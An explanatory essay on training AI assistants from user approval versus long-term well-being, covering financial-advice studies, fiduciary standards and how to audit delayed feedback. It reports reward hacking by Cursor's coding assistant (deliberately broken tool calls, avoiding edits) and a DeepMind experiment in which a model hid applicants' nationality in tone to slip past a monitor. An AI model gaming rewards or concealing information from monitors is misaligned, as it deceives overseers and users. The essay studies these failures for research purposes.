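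Experts can judge advice before anyone acts on it, and they can account for the odds. However, they know less about the user's life than she does, and they may have something to sell, as the financial advisers in Boston did. Experts also disagree about which advice is best. It is easier to say what an adviser should consider before recommending anything, as rules on suitable financial advice do.

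### Willingness to take risks and the capacity to bear them

According to *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026), these rules require advisers to assess both a client's willingness to take risks and her capacity to bear them. Her willingness depends on her attitude and aims. Her capacity depends on her resources, when she will need the money and how much of it she must keep available. The woman who wants $2,000 of call options is clearly willing to take the risk, but if the money is next month's rent, she has almost no capacity to bear it. Her approval of Reply A is evidence only of her willingness.

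Ross and Lo tested whether four OpenAI models take both into account. They generated 1,000 imaginary clients, varying characteristics such as age, income, savings, debt and stated risk tolerance almost independently so that they could separate the effects. Each model divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo then fitted simpler statistical models to predict these allocations from the clients' characteristics, and calculated each characteristic's share of the predictive weight. The table gives the share for stated risk tolerance in predicting how much of a client's money each OpenAI model put into stocks.

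| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

Ross and Lo measured how concentrated the weights were by squaring each one and adding the squares. If a single characteristic decided everything, the total would be 1, while ten equally important characteristics would give 0.1. Without web search, GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks. Nearly all of this came from risk tolerance, which had a weight of 0.882 and so contributed 0.778. Its advice was close to a simple rule of recommending more stocks to clients who said they could tolerate more risk.

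The newer models relied less on this rule, and some of their other recommendations did reflect capacity. GPT-5.4's advice on cash and savings depended most on how much money the client had readily available. Web search helped unevenly, and it led three of the four models to recommend more similar portfolios to different clients.

The study can't establish how much weight risk tolerance should have. Ross and Lo accept that reasonable advisers would disagree about the right portfolio, and they note that earlier researchers had found the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate. But two clients with the same risk tolerance can differ greatly in how much they can afford to lose. People also overstate their risk tolerance when markets rise and understate it after losses, so an assistant that relies on what they say will tend to recommend more stocks after prices have risen. Ross and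 Lo didn't compare models that differed only in their training, so we don't know whether training on approval contributed to the pattern.

### A lifetime of following AI advice

A broader study, *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), found that people would often do better financially by following a general-purpose assistant's advice than by carrying on as they were. The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing, and kept 952 of the responses. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89, with realistic wages, job losses and investment returns. Every year, each simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a request that a real person in similar circumstances had written, with the figures updated, and followed its advice.

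A third of the real respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Nearly all the simulated people invested in stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and almost all had more than $10,000 by age 30. The advice also changed sensibly with people's concerns. When someone mentioned inflation or a possible recession, for example, GPT-5.2 recommended that they save about four percentage points more of their income. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice overall.

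These substantial benefits count against the idea that assistants trained partly on approval just tell people what they want to hear. But each request was a single message, so the study couldn't show whether the assistant would have given way if a user had argued. The benefits also depend on people following the advice for years. A single round of advice would have raised the proportion of respondents who owned stocks by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Real people may not follow the advice at all, and most of the German brokerage's customers didn't.

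The simulated people arguably saved too much. Choukhmane and colleagues compared the advice with a standard economic model of how people should spread their spending over their lives. To reproduce GPT-5.2's recommendations, the researchers had to assume that people value a benefit next year 3.4% more than the same benefit this year. Someone with these preferences would value a benefit 40 years away almost four times as much as one today.

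One 25-year-old respondent had asked for ways to enjoy life more without sacrificing savings. When a simulated 26-year-old with an after-tax income of $62,223 a year sent the same request, the assistant's advice amounted to saving $17,845, or 29% of that income. Over 98% of the withdrawals it recommended in retirement were 4% or less of a person's savings, whereas those based on the economic model were almost always larger. When simulated people lost their jobs, their incomes fell by about half and the advice cut their spending by about as much, even when they had enough savings to cut less. Developers who judged the assistant only by how much money people accumulated would see all this caution as good advice.

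Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may be setting high savings targets because people usually fall short of them. If so, anyone who follows its advice exactly will save too much. The excess shrank when the request described the person's finances fully and asked for professional advice in her best interest.

What people wrote affected the advice in other ways too. Requests from people who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth at age 60, and requests from people with lower financial literacy led to 4.1% less. When the researchers added "I am a woman" to a request instead of "I am a man", GPT-5.2 recommended putting 0.54 percentage points less into diversified stock funds. The difference is small, but the user would have no way of noticing it, so her rating couldn't correct it.

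### The case for training on well-being

Denton et al. and Anderson et al. both argue that developers should train assistants for people's long-term well-being. They mostly cite evidence about harms from AI use, and their remedies are still proposals.

Denton and colleagues reviewed research on how long-term use of AI may affect people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. In one year-long study, for example, AI made cancer specialists more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. This is evidence that a tool can harm people over time even if it helps them at first. It doesn't show that training on approval caused the harm, since people may lose skills when they use any tool they can rely on. Denton and colleagues accept that training is only one of several causes of the harms they describe.

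Anderson and colleagues focus on personal advice. Besides the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic replies, they cite a study in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being didn't improve. They also cite news reports of users who became delusional during long conversations with chatbots. The reports are evidence that severe harm can happen, but not of how often it does or whether different training would prevent it.

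They propose that developers offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being and keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding. In the new mode, the user would choose between a concierge that carries out her requests, a collaborator that thinks them through with her and a coach that challenges her. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and she could overrule it.

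Anderson and colleagues describe several ways to train such a mode. The least demanding is to score individual replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging someone to consider another person's point of view. A more demanding method is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by how much regret or clarity people later report. Neither team trained an assistant in any of these ways, so their papers provide no evidence that doing so would improve people's lives. Scoring replies for features could easily repeat the problem with approval, because an assistant can learn to mention another point of view without helping anyone understand it. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers would first have to check such features against outcomes that matter.

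A "long-term" target doesn't necessarily measure welfare either. Denton and colleagues describe how social media and video platforms moved from counting clicks to optimising for long-term value, but usually measured that value by whether people kept using the product. Someone can keep using a product because it has become a bad habit.

### Standards for a good assistant

Developers could judge how an assistant behaves instead of how its users' lives turn out. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards. They argue that developers already do part of this. When a rater chooses the more truthful of two replies, she is judging how well each meets a standard, and may not be saying which one she would like to receive.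 Her choice is then evidence about the standard, so a developer has grounds to discount it if she was mistaken.

They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It considers values that may matter more to her than her immediate request, and it avoids harming other people. If she asked about the call options, it would explain the odds, ask what the $2,000 is for and leave the decision to her.

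This resembles the duty of a fiduciary, who is legally required to act with loyalty and care towards a client. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) explain that such duties exist partly because clients depend on experts who have more knowledge and power than they do, and partly because no contract can specify everything the expert should do. Both reasons apply to a user who can't check an assistant's advice. Loyalty requires fiduciaries to put the client's interests ahead of their own. Care often means following an accepted professional standard, such as the prudent investor rule for trustees who invest other people's money, which is based on modern portfolio theory.

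The two approaches differ in whose interests count. A fiduciary is loyal to the client, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to have a say in the standard. When a user asks for help with an angry message to her former partner, their approach would also consider his interests. Fiduciary duties have a practical advantage because courts can review an adviser's conduct and impose penalties. Nobody has yet negotiated equivalent duties for general-purpose assistants. Benthall and Shekman list some that other scholars have suggested, such as avoiding conflicts of interest and being open about what the system optimises. A developer that rewarded its assistant for keeping people talking would have trouble avoiding a conflict of interest if a shorter conversation would serve them better.

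Standards of conduct make luck less of a problem, because an auditor doesn't have to wait for the earnings report to check whether the assistant asked about the rent. But an assistant can ask the right questions and then make little use of the answers. The models in Ross and Lo's study had each client's full details, yet many of their recommendations depended mainly on a single detail.

It may also be impossible to get everyone to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that people would agree to if they negotiated, and letting people use different assistants where the choice affects hardly anyone else. Using different assistants works well for hobbies and personal finances, but setting shared standards still requires somebody to guess what people would agree to, and in practice the developer would often do the guessing.

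### Who decides what is good for the user

Knowing what is good for someone doesn't by itself give anyone the right to impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can hold a demanding view of what makes a life go well and still oppose all paternalistic interference. For example, someone could consistently believe that the woman's options trade is bad for her and that nobody should stop her.

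A developer's judgment about users' interests matters more when its assistant has many users. A financial adviser who thinks everyone should save more affects a few hundred clients, who can find another adviser, while a popular assistant whose advice favors saving affects many millions of people, few of whom will know that it does. GPT-5.2's advice was already unusually patient, although OpenAI may never have decided that it should be. Leaving welfare out of the training target therefore doesn't make an assistant neutral. Making welfare an explicit target would at least give people something to dispute, but it would also let a developer present its own commercial interests as concern for its users.

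Robert Sugden, one of the economists who criticised the idea of a rational self hidden inside each person, offers an alternative to welfare in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He argues that economists should care about people's opportunities to get whatever they want, without judging whether those wants are wise or consistent. A trader who wants to sell in the morning and hold in the afternoon benefits from being free to do either. He may regard both choices as his own and see no need for anyone to correct them.

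This is a good argument against refusing to answer the woman's question. It doesn't favour the cheerful reply over the cautious one, because both explain how to place the order. It also doesn't support training on approval alone. If most raters prefer Reply A, training makes replies like Reply B rarer for everyone, which takes an opportunity away from people who would have liked a warning. Sugden's approach is less helpful for people who want fewer opportunities, such as a trader who would be happier without a trading app on her phone. She could choose a binding limit on her trading, but it would protect her only by removing choices she may later want.

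Several researchers think that consent can reconcile promoting users' welfare with respecting their freedom. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to support human flourishing. They distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that others set for her, and would let one person choose a system that simply follows instructions and another choose one that helps her live up to her long-term aims. Anderson and colleagues' optional mode follows the same principle.

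Letting users opt in to a well-being mode answers much of the objection to paternalism, but it may miss the people who most need the mode. Few of the German brokerage's customers accepted its free advice, and those who most needed it were the least likely to accept. If the same happened with assistants, most vulnerable users would stay with the version trained on approval. Turning the well-being mode on by default would reach more of them, but the developer would then be choosing for everyone who never opens the settings. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults can steer people and want developers to audit those defaults.

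A default that users can override also helps people who haven't thought about a decision more than it helps people who are tempted. In Heimer and colleagues' study, most participants who reached a limit they could override kept betting. An assistant could let users choose in advance to delay any override by a day. A user would have chosen this restriction herself, though she might still resent it later.

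Honest warnings are easier to defend, because they add information without removing options. A warning takes an experienced trader a few seconds to read, and it may change a novice's mind. Warnings won't stop everyone. When German advisers explained to clients how they were paid, the explanations had no noticeable effect. But a person who understands a risk and takes it anyway has at least made an informed choice.

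Even honest warnings can steer people, because somebody has to decide which risks to mention. An assistant that always warned about losing money and never about saving too much would push people towards caution. Repeating a warning can also turn it into pressure. If the woman says that she knows the odds and is using spare cash, the assistant has little reason to warn her again. If she says that the money is next month's rent, it should tell her plainly that the trade is a bad idea. After that, withholding the steps would do little to protect her, since she could find them in her broker's app.

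## Building and auditing a training signal

A developer can't collect a considered judgment, let alone a measure of welfare, for every reply its assistant writes. It can do so for a random sample, and use the sample to learn where immediate approval is good enough to train on. That takes five steps:

1. Sort tasks by whether users can check the reply when they rate it.
2. Decide what approval may do for each kind of task.
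3. Ask a random sample of users again later, or measure what happened to them.
4. Compare how the two signals rank the same replies, by subject and by group of users.
5. Fix in advance the result that would stop a release.

### Sorting tasks by what users can check

An investor may wait years to learn whether an assistant's advice was good. Someone who leaves a partner on an assistant's advice may never find out, because she can't know how staying would have gone.

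Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how much this matters when a model learns from users' reactions, using small models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each model worked by day, and every night Kongsilp trained it on its attempts that a judge had accepted. Nearly all of the 127 runs lasted between 14 days and a year. In most of them, the model did 30 shopping tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online store, and was regularly tested on 50 tasks it never trained on. The first comparison varied who chose the training examples.

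| Who chose the examples | Average exam score on day 14 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The true outcome of each purchase | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself, without hearing the user | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

Models that judged their own work improved for several days and then declined. Five more self-judging models, which also received user feedback, ran for a year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a single run that learned from true outcomes ended at 61. The comparison is imperfect because every trained model except those using true outcomes could retry failed tasks and learn from the retries.

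Kongsilp then used a separate, fixed model to make the decision from users' reactions. The simulated users now behaved more like people, and some thanked the assistant warmly after it had failed. One version of the separate model wrongly classified these thanks as approval. Three of the five shopping models trained with that version learned from one to three such failures on the first night and never recovered.

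The next version first checked whether a reaction clearly judged the result. On recorded reactions, it labeled 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of the five shopping models trained with it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. But clear approval was rare, so they trained on about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for models that used true outcomes. By day 60 their scores had dropped to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. Kongsilp does not determine the cause.

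Interpreting users' reactions more accurately didn't help when the users were mistaken. In a customer-service test, simulated customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Over 30 days of training on those thanks, the larger models' completion rate on exam tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so the customers' ignorance can't explain the whole decline. The gap was wider on airline tasks, which both groups practised. Models trained on true outcomes finished at 35%, and those trained on thanks at 2%.

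Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, models with a larger share of failures among their examples ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of -0.81). The correlation is partly circular, since a collapsed model produces almost nothing but failures. The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 models that relied on a reader learned from a failure that night, and six of the seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

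These models are tiny, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase before running out of steps. One bad example would also matter far less among millions of ratings. But more ratings don't correct a mistake that users share, and no way of interpreting users' thanks can supply information they didn't have. Kongsilp advises learning from a user's judgment only where the user could check the result.

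Sorting conversations by subject is a reasonable start. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment in about 5% of Claude conversations about health and about 5% of those about society and culture. The rate was higher for relationships and far lower for software. But subject isn't enough, because working code can contain a hidden security flaw, and a question about a partner may only concern the spelling of a text message. A language model could sort conversations by what the user could verify. The developer should check some of its decisions by hand, since risky advice misclassified as verifiable would skip the later steps.

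### What approval may do

| When the user can check | Example | Reasonable use of approval |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Code that runs, a shorter email | Direct reward, alongside automatic tests |
| Later | Investment advice, a travel plan | Ranking a few candidate replies, with a later check |
| Perhaps never | Whether to leave a partner | Flagging faults for someone to review |

Using user responses directly as the reward makes the fullest use of what users know, and it is cheap. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes training the Cursor editor's coding assistant this way, with a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the assistant's edits became 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit survives is a better signal than a thumbs-up because the user has had some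 chance to run the code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model raised an immediate measure, the acceptance rate of suggestions, by 12%, and a later one, the number of characters users accepted and kept, by 20%.

Cursor's assistant still found ways to exploit the reward. The team had been discarding examples in which it called a tool incorrectly, so it learned to avoid low scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The team noticed the second problem when the rate of edits fell, and changed the reward. Training on hearts, by contrast, made Meta's assistant ask fewer questions, and neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking.

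Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users because they are trying to get something done. This is plausible for code, since users soon notice when it doesn't work, but much less plausible for replies that leave them happy with a false belief.

Ranking a few candidates, as Meta's second team did, reduces the effect of errors in user approval but doesn't remove it, so the developer also needs a later check. The most cautious option is to use thumbs-downs to find replies for reviewers to examine and to give thumbs-ups no weight. This is slow and expensive, and it misses harmful replies that users like. For advice that users may never be able to check, the reward would then have to come from trained raters applying a standard of good advice.

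Many replies belong in more than one row. For example, the developer could ask the woman with the call options whether the instructions worked, and ask a rater who knows how such trades usually turn out to judge the cheerful remark about her timing.

### Asking again later

The developer should choose the sample of users before seeing any ratings, so that it includes people who never rate anything. The developer should also randomly assign users to versions of the assistant, so that differences between users don't distort the comparison.

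The developer can then ask users for a judgment or measure an outcome. Users can judge whatever they care about, but politeness and hindsight affect their judgments. Politeness doesn't affect an outcome such as a returned purchase or a deleted edit, but the outcome covers only one consequence of the reply. Collecting both for part of the sample shows how closely they agree.

A later judgment also needs something to compare it with. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in a control group, their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. On a five-point scale of how much better the advice had made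 them feel, they rated it about one point higher than people who hadn't followed it.

These answers alone don't show that the advice worked, though a developer who had nothing else might conclude that it did. People in the control group who had followed suggestions about their hobbies also gave higher ratings, by the same amount. After two to three weeks, the two groups' well-being had changed about equally. People who follow suggestions may be more willing to improve their lives, or to say that they have.

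Comparing two versions of an assistant shows which is better, but not whether people would do better without either. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. Weekly surveys covered people's satisfaction with their social lives as well as their opinion of the AI. Ratings of the AI's replies would be unlikely to reveal the harm named in the title.

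Some researchers already ask about regret directly. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared personalised chatbots with an ordinary one and found no significant difference in how much people regretted their decisions or what they had shared. Participants rated all the chatbots, including the ordinary one, as more competent as the sessions went on. A rise in an assistant's ratings over time could therefore come from users getting used to it.

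The right delay depends on the advice, since an options trade may be over in a day and a career change takes years. A developer that can't wait could borrow methods from advertising, where companies often learn only weeks later whether an ad led to a sale. *DMRL* (2026) describes methods that correct for customers who haven't bought yet but still might, and others that estimate long-term results from early behaviour. The first kind would keep a developer from assuming that users are satisfied just because they haven't complained by the third day. The second relies on a short-term signal again, so it is safe only while the developer keeps checking its estimates against the answers users actually give later.

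### A worked audit

In a hypothetical audit, a developer takes 2,000 users who ask about risky trades and randomly gives half an encouraging reply and half a cautioning one. Each user rates the reply immediately. After 30 days, each user either endorses the reply or regrets it, meaning she thinks it served her badly.

| Result per 1,000 users | Encouraging reply | Cautioning reply |
|---|---|---|
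| Thumbs-up at once | 800 | 600 |
| Endorse it after 30 days | 450 | 650 |
| Regret it after 30 days | 550 | 350 |

The two signals rank the replies in opposite orders. Training on thumbs-ups would make encouragement more common, even though more than half of the people who received it later regretted it.

The developer might try to compromise by blending the signals, giving the later one a share w of the total weight:

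score = (1 - w) × thumbs-up rate + w × endorsement rate

If w is the weight on the later signal, the encouraging reply scores 0.80 - 0.35w and the cautioning one 0.60 + 0.05w. The cautioning reply therefore scores higher only when w is above 0.5. At 30%, the encouraging reply still scores higher, 0.695 to 0.615. A developer could truthfully say that it trains on long-term feedback and still reward the reply that more people regret.

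The later signal may have even less influence than its nominal weight suggests. Anderson and colleagues point out that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows, and that the more plentiful signal tends to dominate training. Combining the two ratings makes sense if the first measures something the second misses, such as whether the reply was clear. If both are supposed to measure the quality of the advice and the developer trusts the later one more, the developer has little reason to include the first.

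The totals don't give the regret rate, which is the share of approved replies that users later judge to have served them badly. Of the 800 people who approved of the encouraging reply, at least 350 must have regretted it, because only 450 people endorsed it later. As many as 550 could have regretted it, so the regret rate is between 44% and 69%. For the cautioning reply, it could be anywhere from 0% to 58%. To narrow these ranges, the developer has to keep a record that links each user's two answers.

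### When people don't answer

Few people answer surveys a month later, and those who do may differ from those who don't. For example, 20% of the people who endorse a reply might answer the follow-up, but only 10% of those who regret it, perhaps because they have stopped using the assistant.

| Answers received | Encouraging reply | Cautioning reply |
|---|---|---|
| From people who endorse it | 90 | 130 |
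| From people who regret it | 55 | 35 |
| Endorsement among those who answer | 62% | 79% |

The cautioning reply still does better, but the audit understates regret for both replies. It estimates regret at 38% for the encouraging reply and 21% for the cautioning one, when the true figures are 55% and 35%. A developer that had promised to withdraw any reply that more than half its users regretted would therefore keep the encouraging one. The blend also starts to favour the cautioning reply at a slightly higher weight, about 54%.

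The ranking of the two replies stays the same because missing answers bias both results in the same way. If embarrassment kept more of the encouraged users from answering, so that only 4% of those with regrets responded, measured endorsement of the encouraging reply would rise to 80%, higher than for the cautioning reply.

A low response rate is the obvious warning sign. With only 145 answers about the encouraging reply, anywhere from 90 to 945 of the 1,000 users might endorse it. The developer can narrow this range by choosing some of the silent users at random and trying much harder to reach them, for instance by paying them. If it reached 100 of them, about 42 would endorse the reply. Weighting those answers to represent the 85.5% of users who were silent, and combining them with the original 145, would bring the estimate back to 45%.

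High response rates are possible, since about 95% of Luettgau and colleagues' paid participants returned. But Gebreegziabher and colleagues got both ratings for only 39% of the conversations their browser extension recorded, and the extension missed some conversations people had on their phones.

### Other ways an audit can mislead

If luck drives users' answers about whether they endorse a reply on options trading, endorsement of the same reply will rise and fall with the market. Users who asked in the same good week share that week's luck, so 1,000 answers from that week are much weaker evidence than 1,000 spread over a year. The developer should sample users across many dates and report results separately for those who gained and those who lost. It can also have raters who know the odds, but not the result, judge some of the same replies.

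**Small groups.** Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. A random sample of 1,000 would include about three, and at the response rates above, probably none of those users would answer. The developer can deliberately sample more such conversations and reduce their weight in the overall average. The developer also needs to look at individual harm. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, between 6% and 8% of participants got clearly worse on measures of depression or anxiety. The conversations might have looked harmful without a control group, but the rate was about the same in every group, including the control.

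An audit can mistake retention for benefit. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest estimates "long-term user value" from near-term behaviour, such as whether people look at a picture for more than a second, and treats long-term retention as a goal. A developer that used such a measure in its audit would be comparing one form of approval with another. Usage and benefit can move in opposite directions. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment with people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Those randomly assigned to stop using AI assistants were less lonely and had more social interaction.

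Heavy use isn't proof of harm, either. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week study in which people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes, while the conditions that researchers assigned at random made no significant difference. Heavier users may have had worse outcomes because lonely people use chatbots more. A developer can test whether use itself causes harm by randomly varying something that affects use, such as reminders to return.

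An audit intrudes on users' privacy because the developer must keep conversations for weeks and link them to people it can contact. The most useful conversations may concern debts, illnesses or break-ups. Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept browsing records on each user's computer until the user agreed to share them, but three of their eight participants still wanted finer control, such as approving individual web pages. Strict consent protects people, but many will refuse when the subject is sensitive, so their answers will be missing too. The developer can reduce the intrusion by asking one short question, deleting the link between the two answers once it has counted them, and accepting a less precise result.

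### When the later signal becomes the target

A developer that finds a good measure taken later will be tempted to train on it. Training on simulated hindsight produced better shopping advice, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) warns that rewarding an AI for later consequences can teach it plans that its overseers don't understand.

In one Google DeepMind experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the final decision also shaped the rewriting, and the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality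 found almost none.

Their alternative rewards each step only for its immediate result plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's forecast

Later rewards don't count, so the model gains nothing by setting them up. With this method, the model stopped encoding nationality. The encoding returned when the researchers replaced the forecast with the result of running the decision step.

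An assistant rewarded for a user's endorsement after 30 days could likewise learn to influence that endorsement. If it talks to the woman throughout the month, it might play down her loss or praise her courage shortly before the survey. It has no reason to do that if a rater judges the original reply, knowing the odds and what the money is for. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cure sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can still win over the overseer. The method may also make a model less capable, and they consider it probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

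When users can't check the advice, it is therefore safer to train on informed forecasts and keep most of the users' later answers for auditing. Once a developer rewards those answers, a rise in endorsement is no longer independent evidence that the advice has improved. A developer that does train on them should also track an outcome that is kept out of training and that the assistant can't easily influence, such as users' actual trading losses. If endorsement rose but losses didn't fall, that would suggest the assistant was changing users' opinions of its advice without improving it.

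### Fixing the result that stops a release

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* recommends specifying in advance which changes would count as adverse and why, along with the possible benefits. Without such criteria, a team that wants to release a popular model can explain away almost any warning. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the GPT-4o update.

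If the rule is to stop only when regret is significantly higher with the new version than with the old one, a worse version is more likely to pass a smaller audit. Suppose the true share of users with regrets rises from 35% to 45%, and the developer has 100 answers for each version. The difference would reach statistical significance only about three times in ten, so the worse version would usually pass.

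A stricter rule allows the release only if the data rule out a rise of more than, say, five percentage points. This gives the developer a reason to collect enough answers. If the versions were equally good, the developer would need about 1,430 answers per version for an 80% chance of passing, or roughly 9,500 invitations per version if 15% of people respond. A large company could collect that many in its main subjects, but not for every small group. For small groups, a worrying result could trigger a larger sample and a review of the conversations, while a few confirmed cases of severe harm could stop the release whatever the average.

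Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The developer should therefore choose in advance the few groups whose results can stop a release outright, based on how much harm wrong advice could do to people.

A 30-day audit is hard to combine with fast releases. Jackson and colleagues run Cursor's assistant through a set of tests before each release and look for significant regressions, which suits a product whose users usually respond within an hour. But a developer releasing a version every five hours could release 144 versions before the first 30-day answers arrived. The developer could use the fast cycle for tasks that users can check and release changes to personal and financial advice only after the audit. If a single model handles both, the fast updates can still change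 the advice, so the developer would have to keep a random group of users on an older version and compare the two versions every month.
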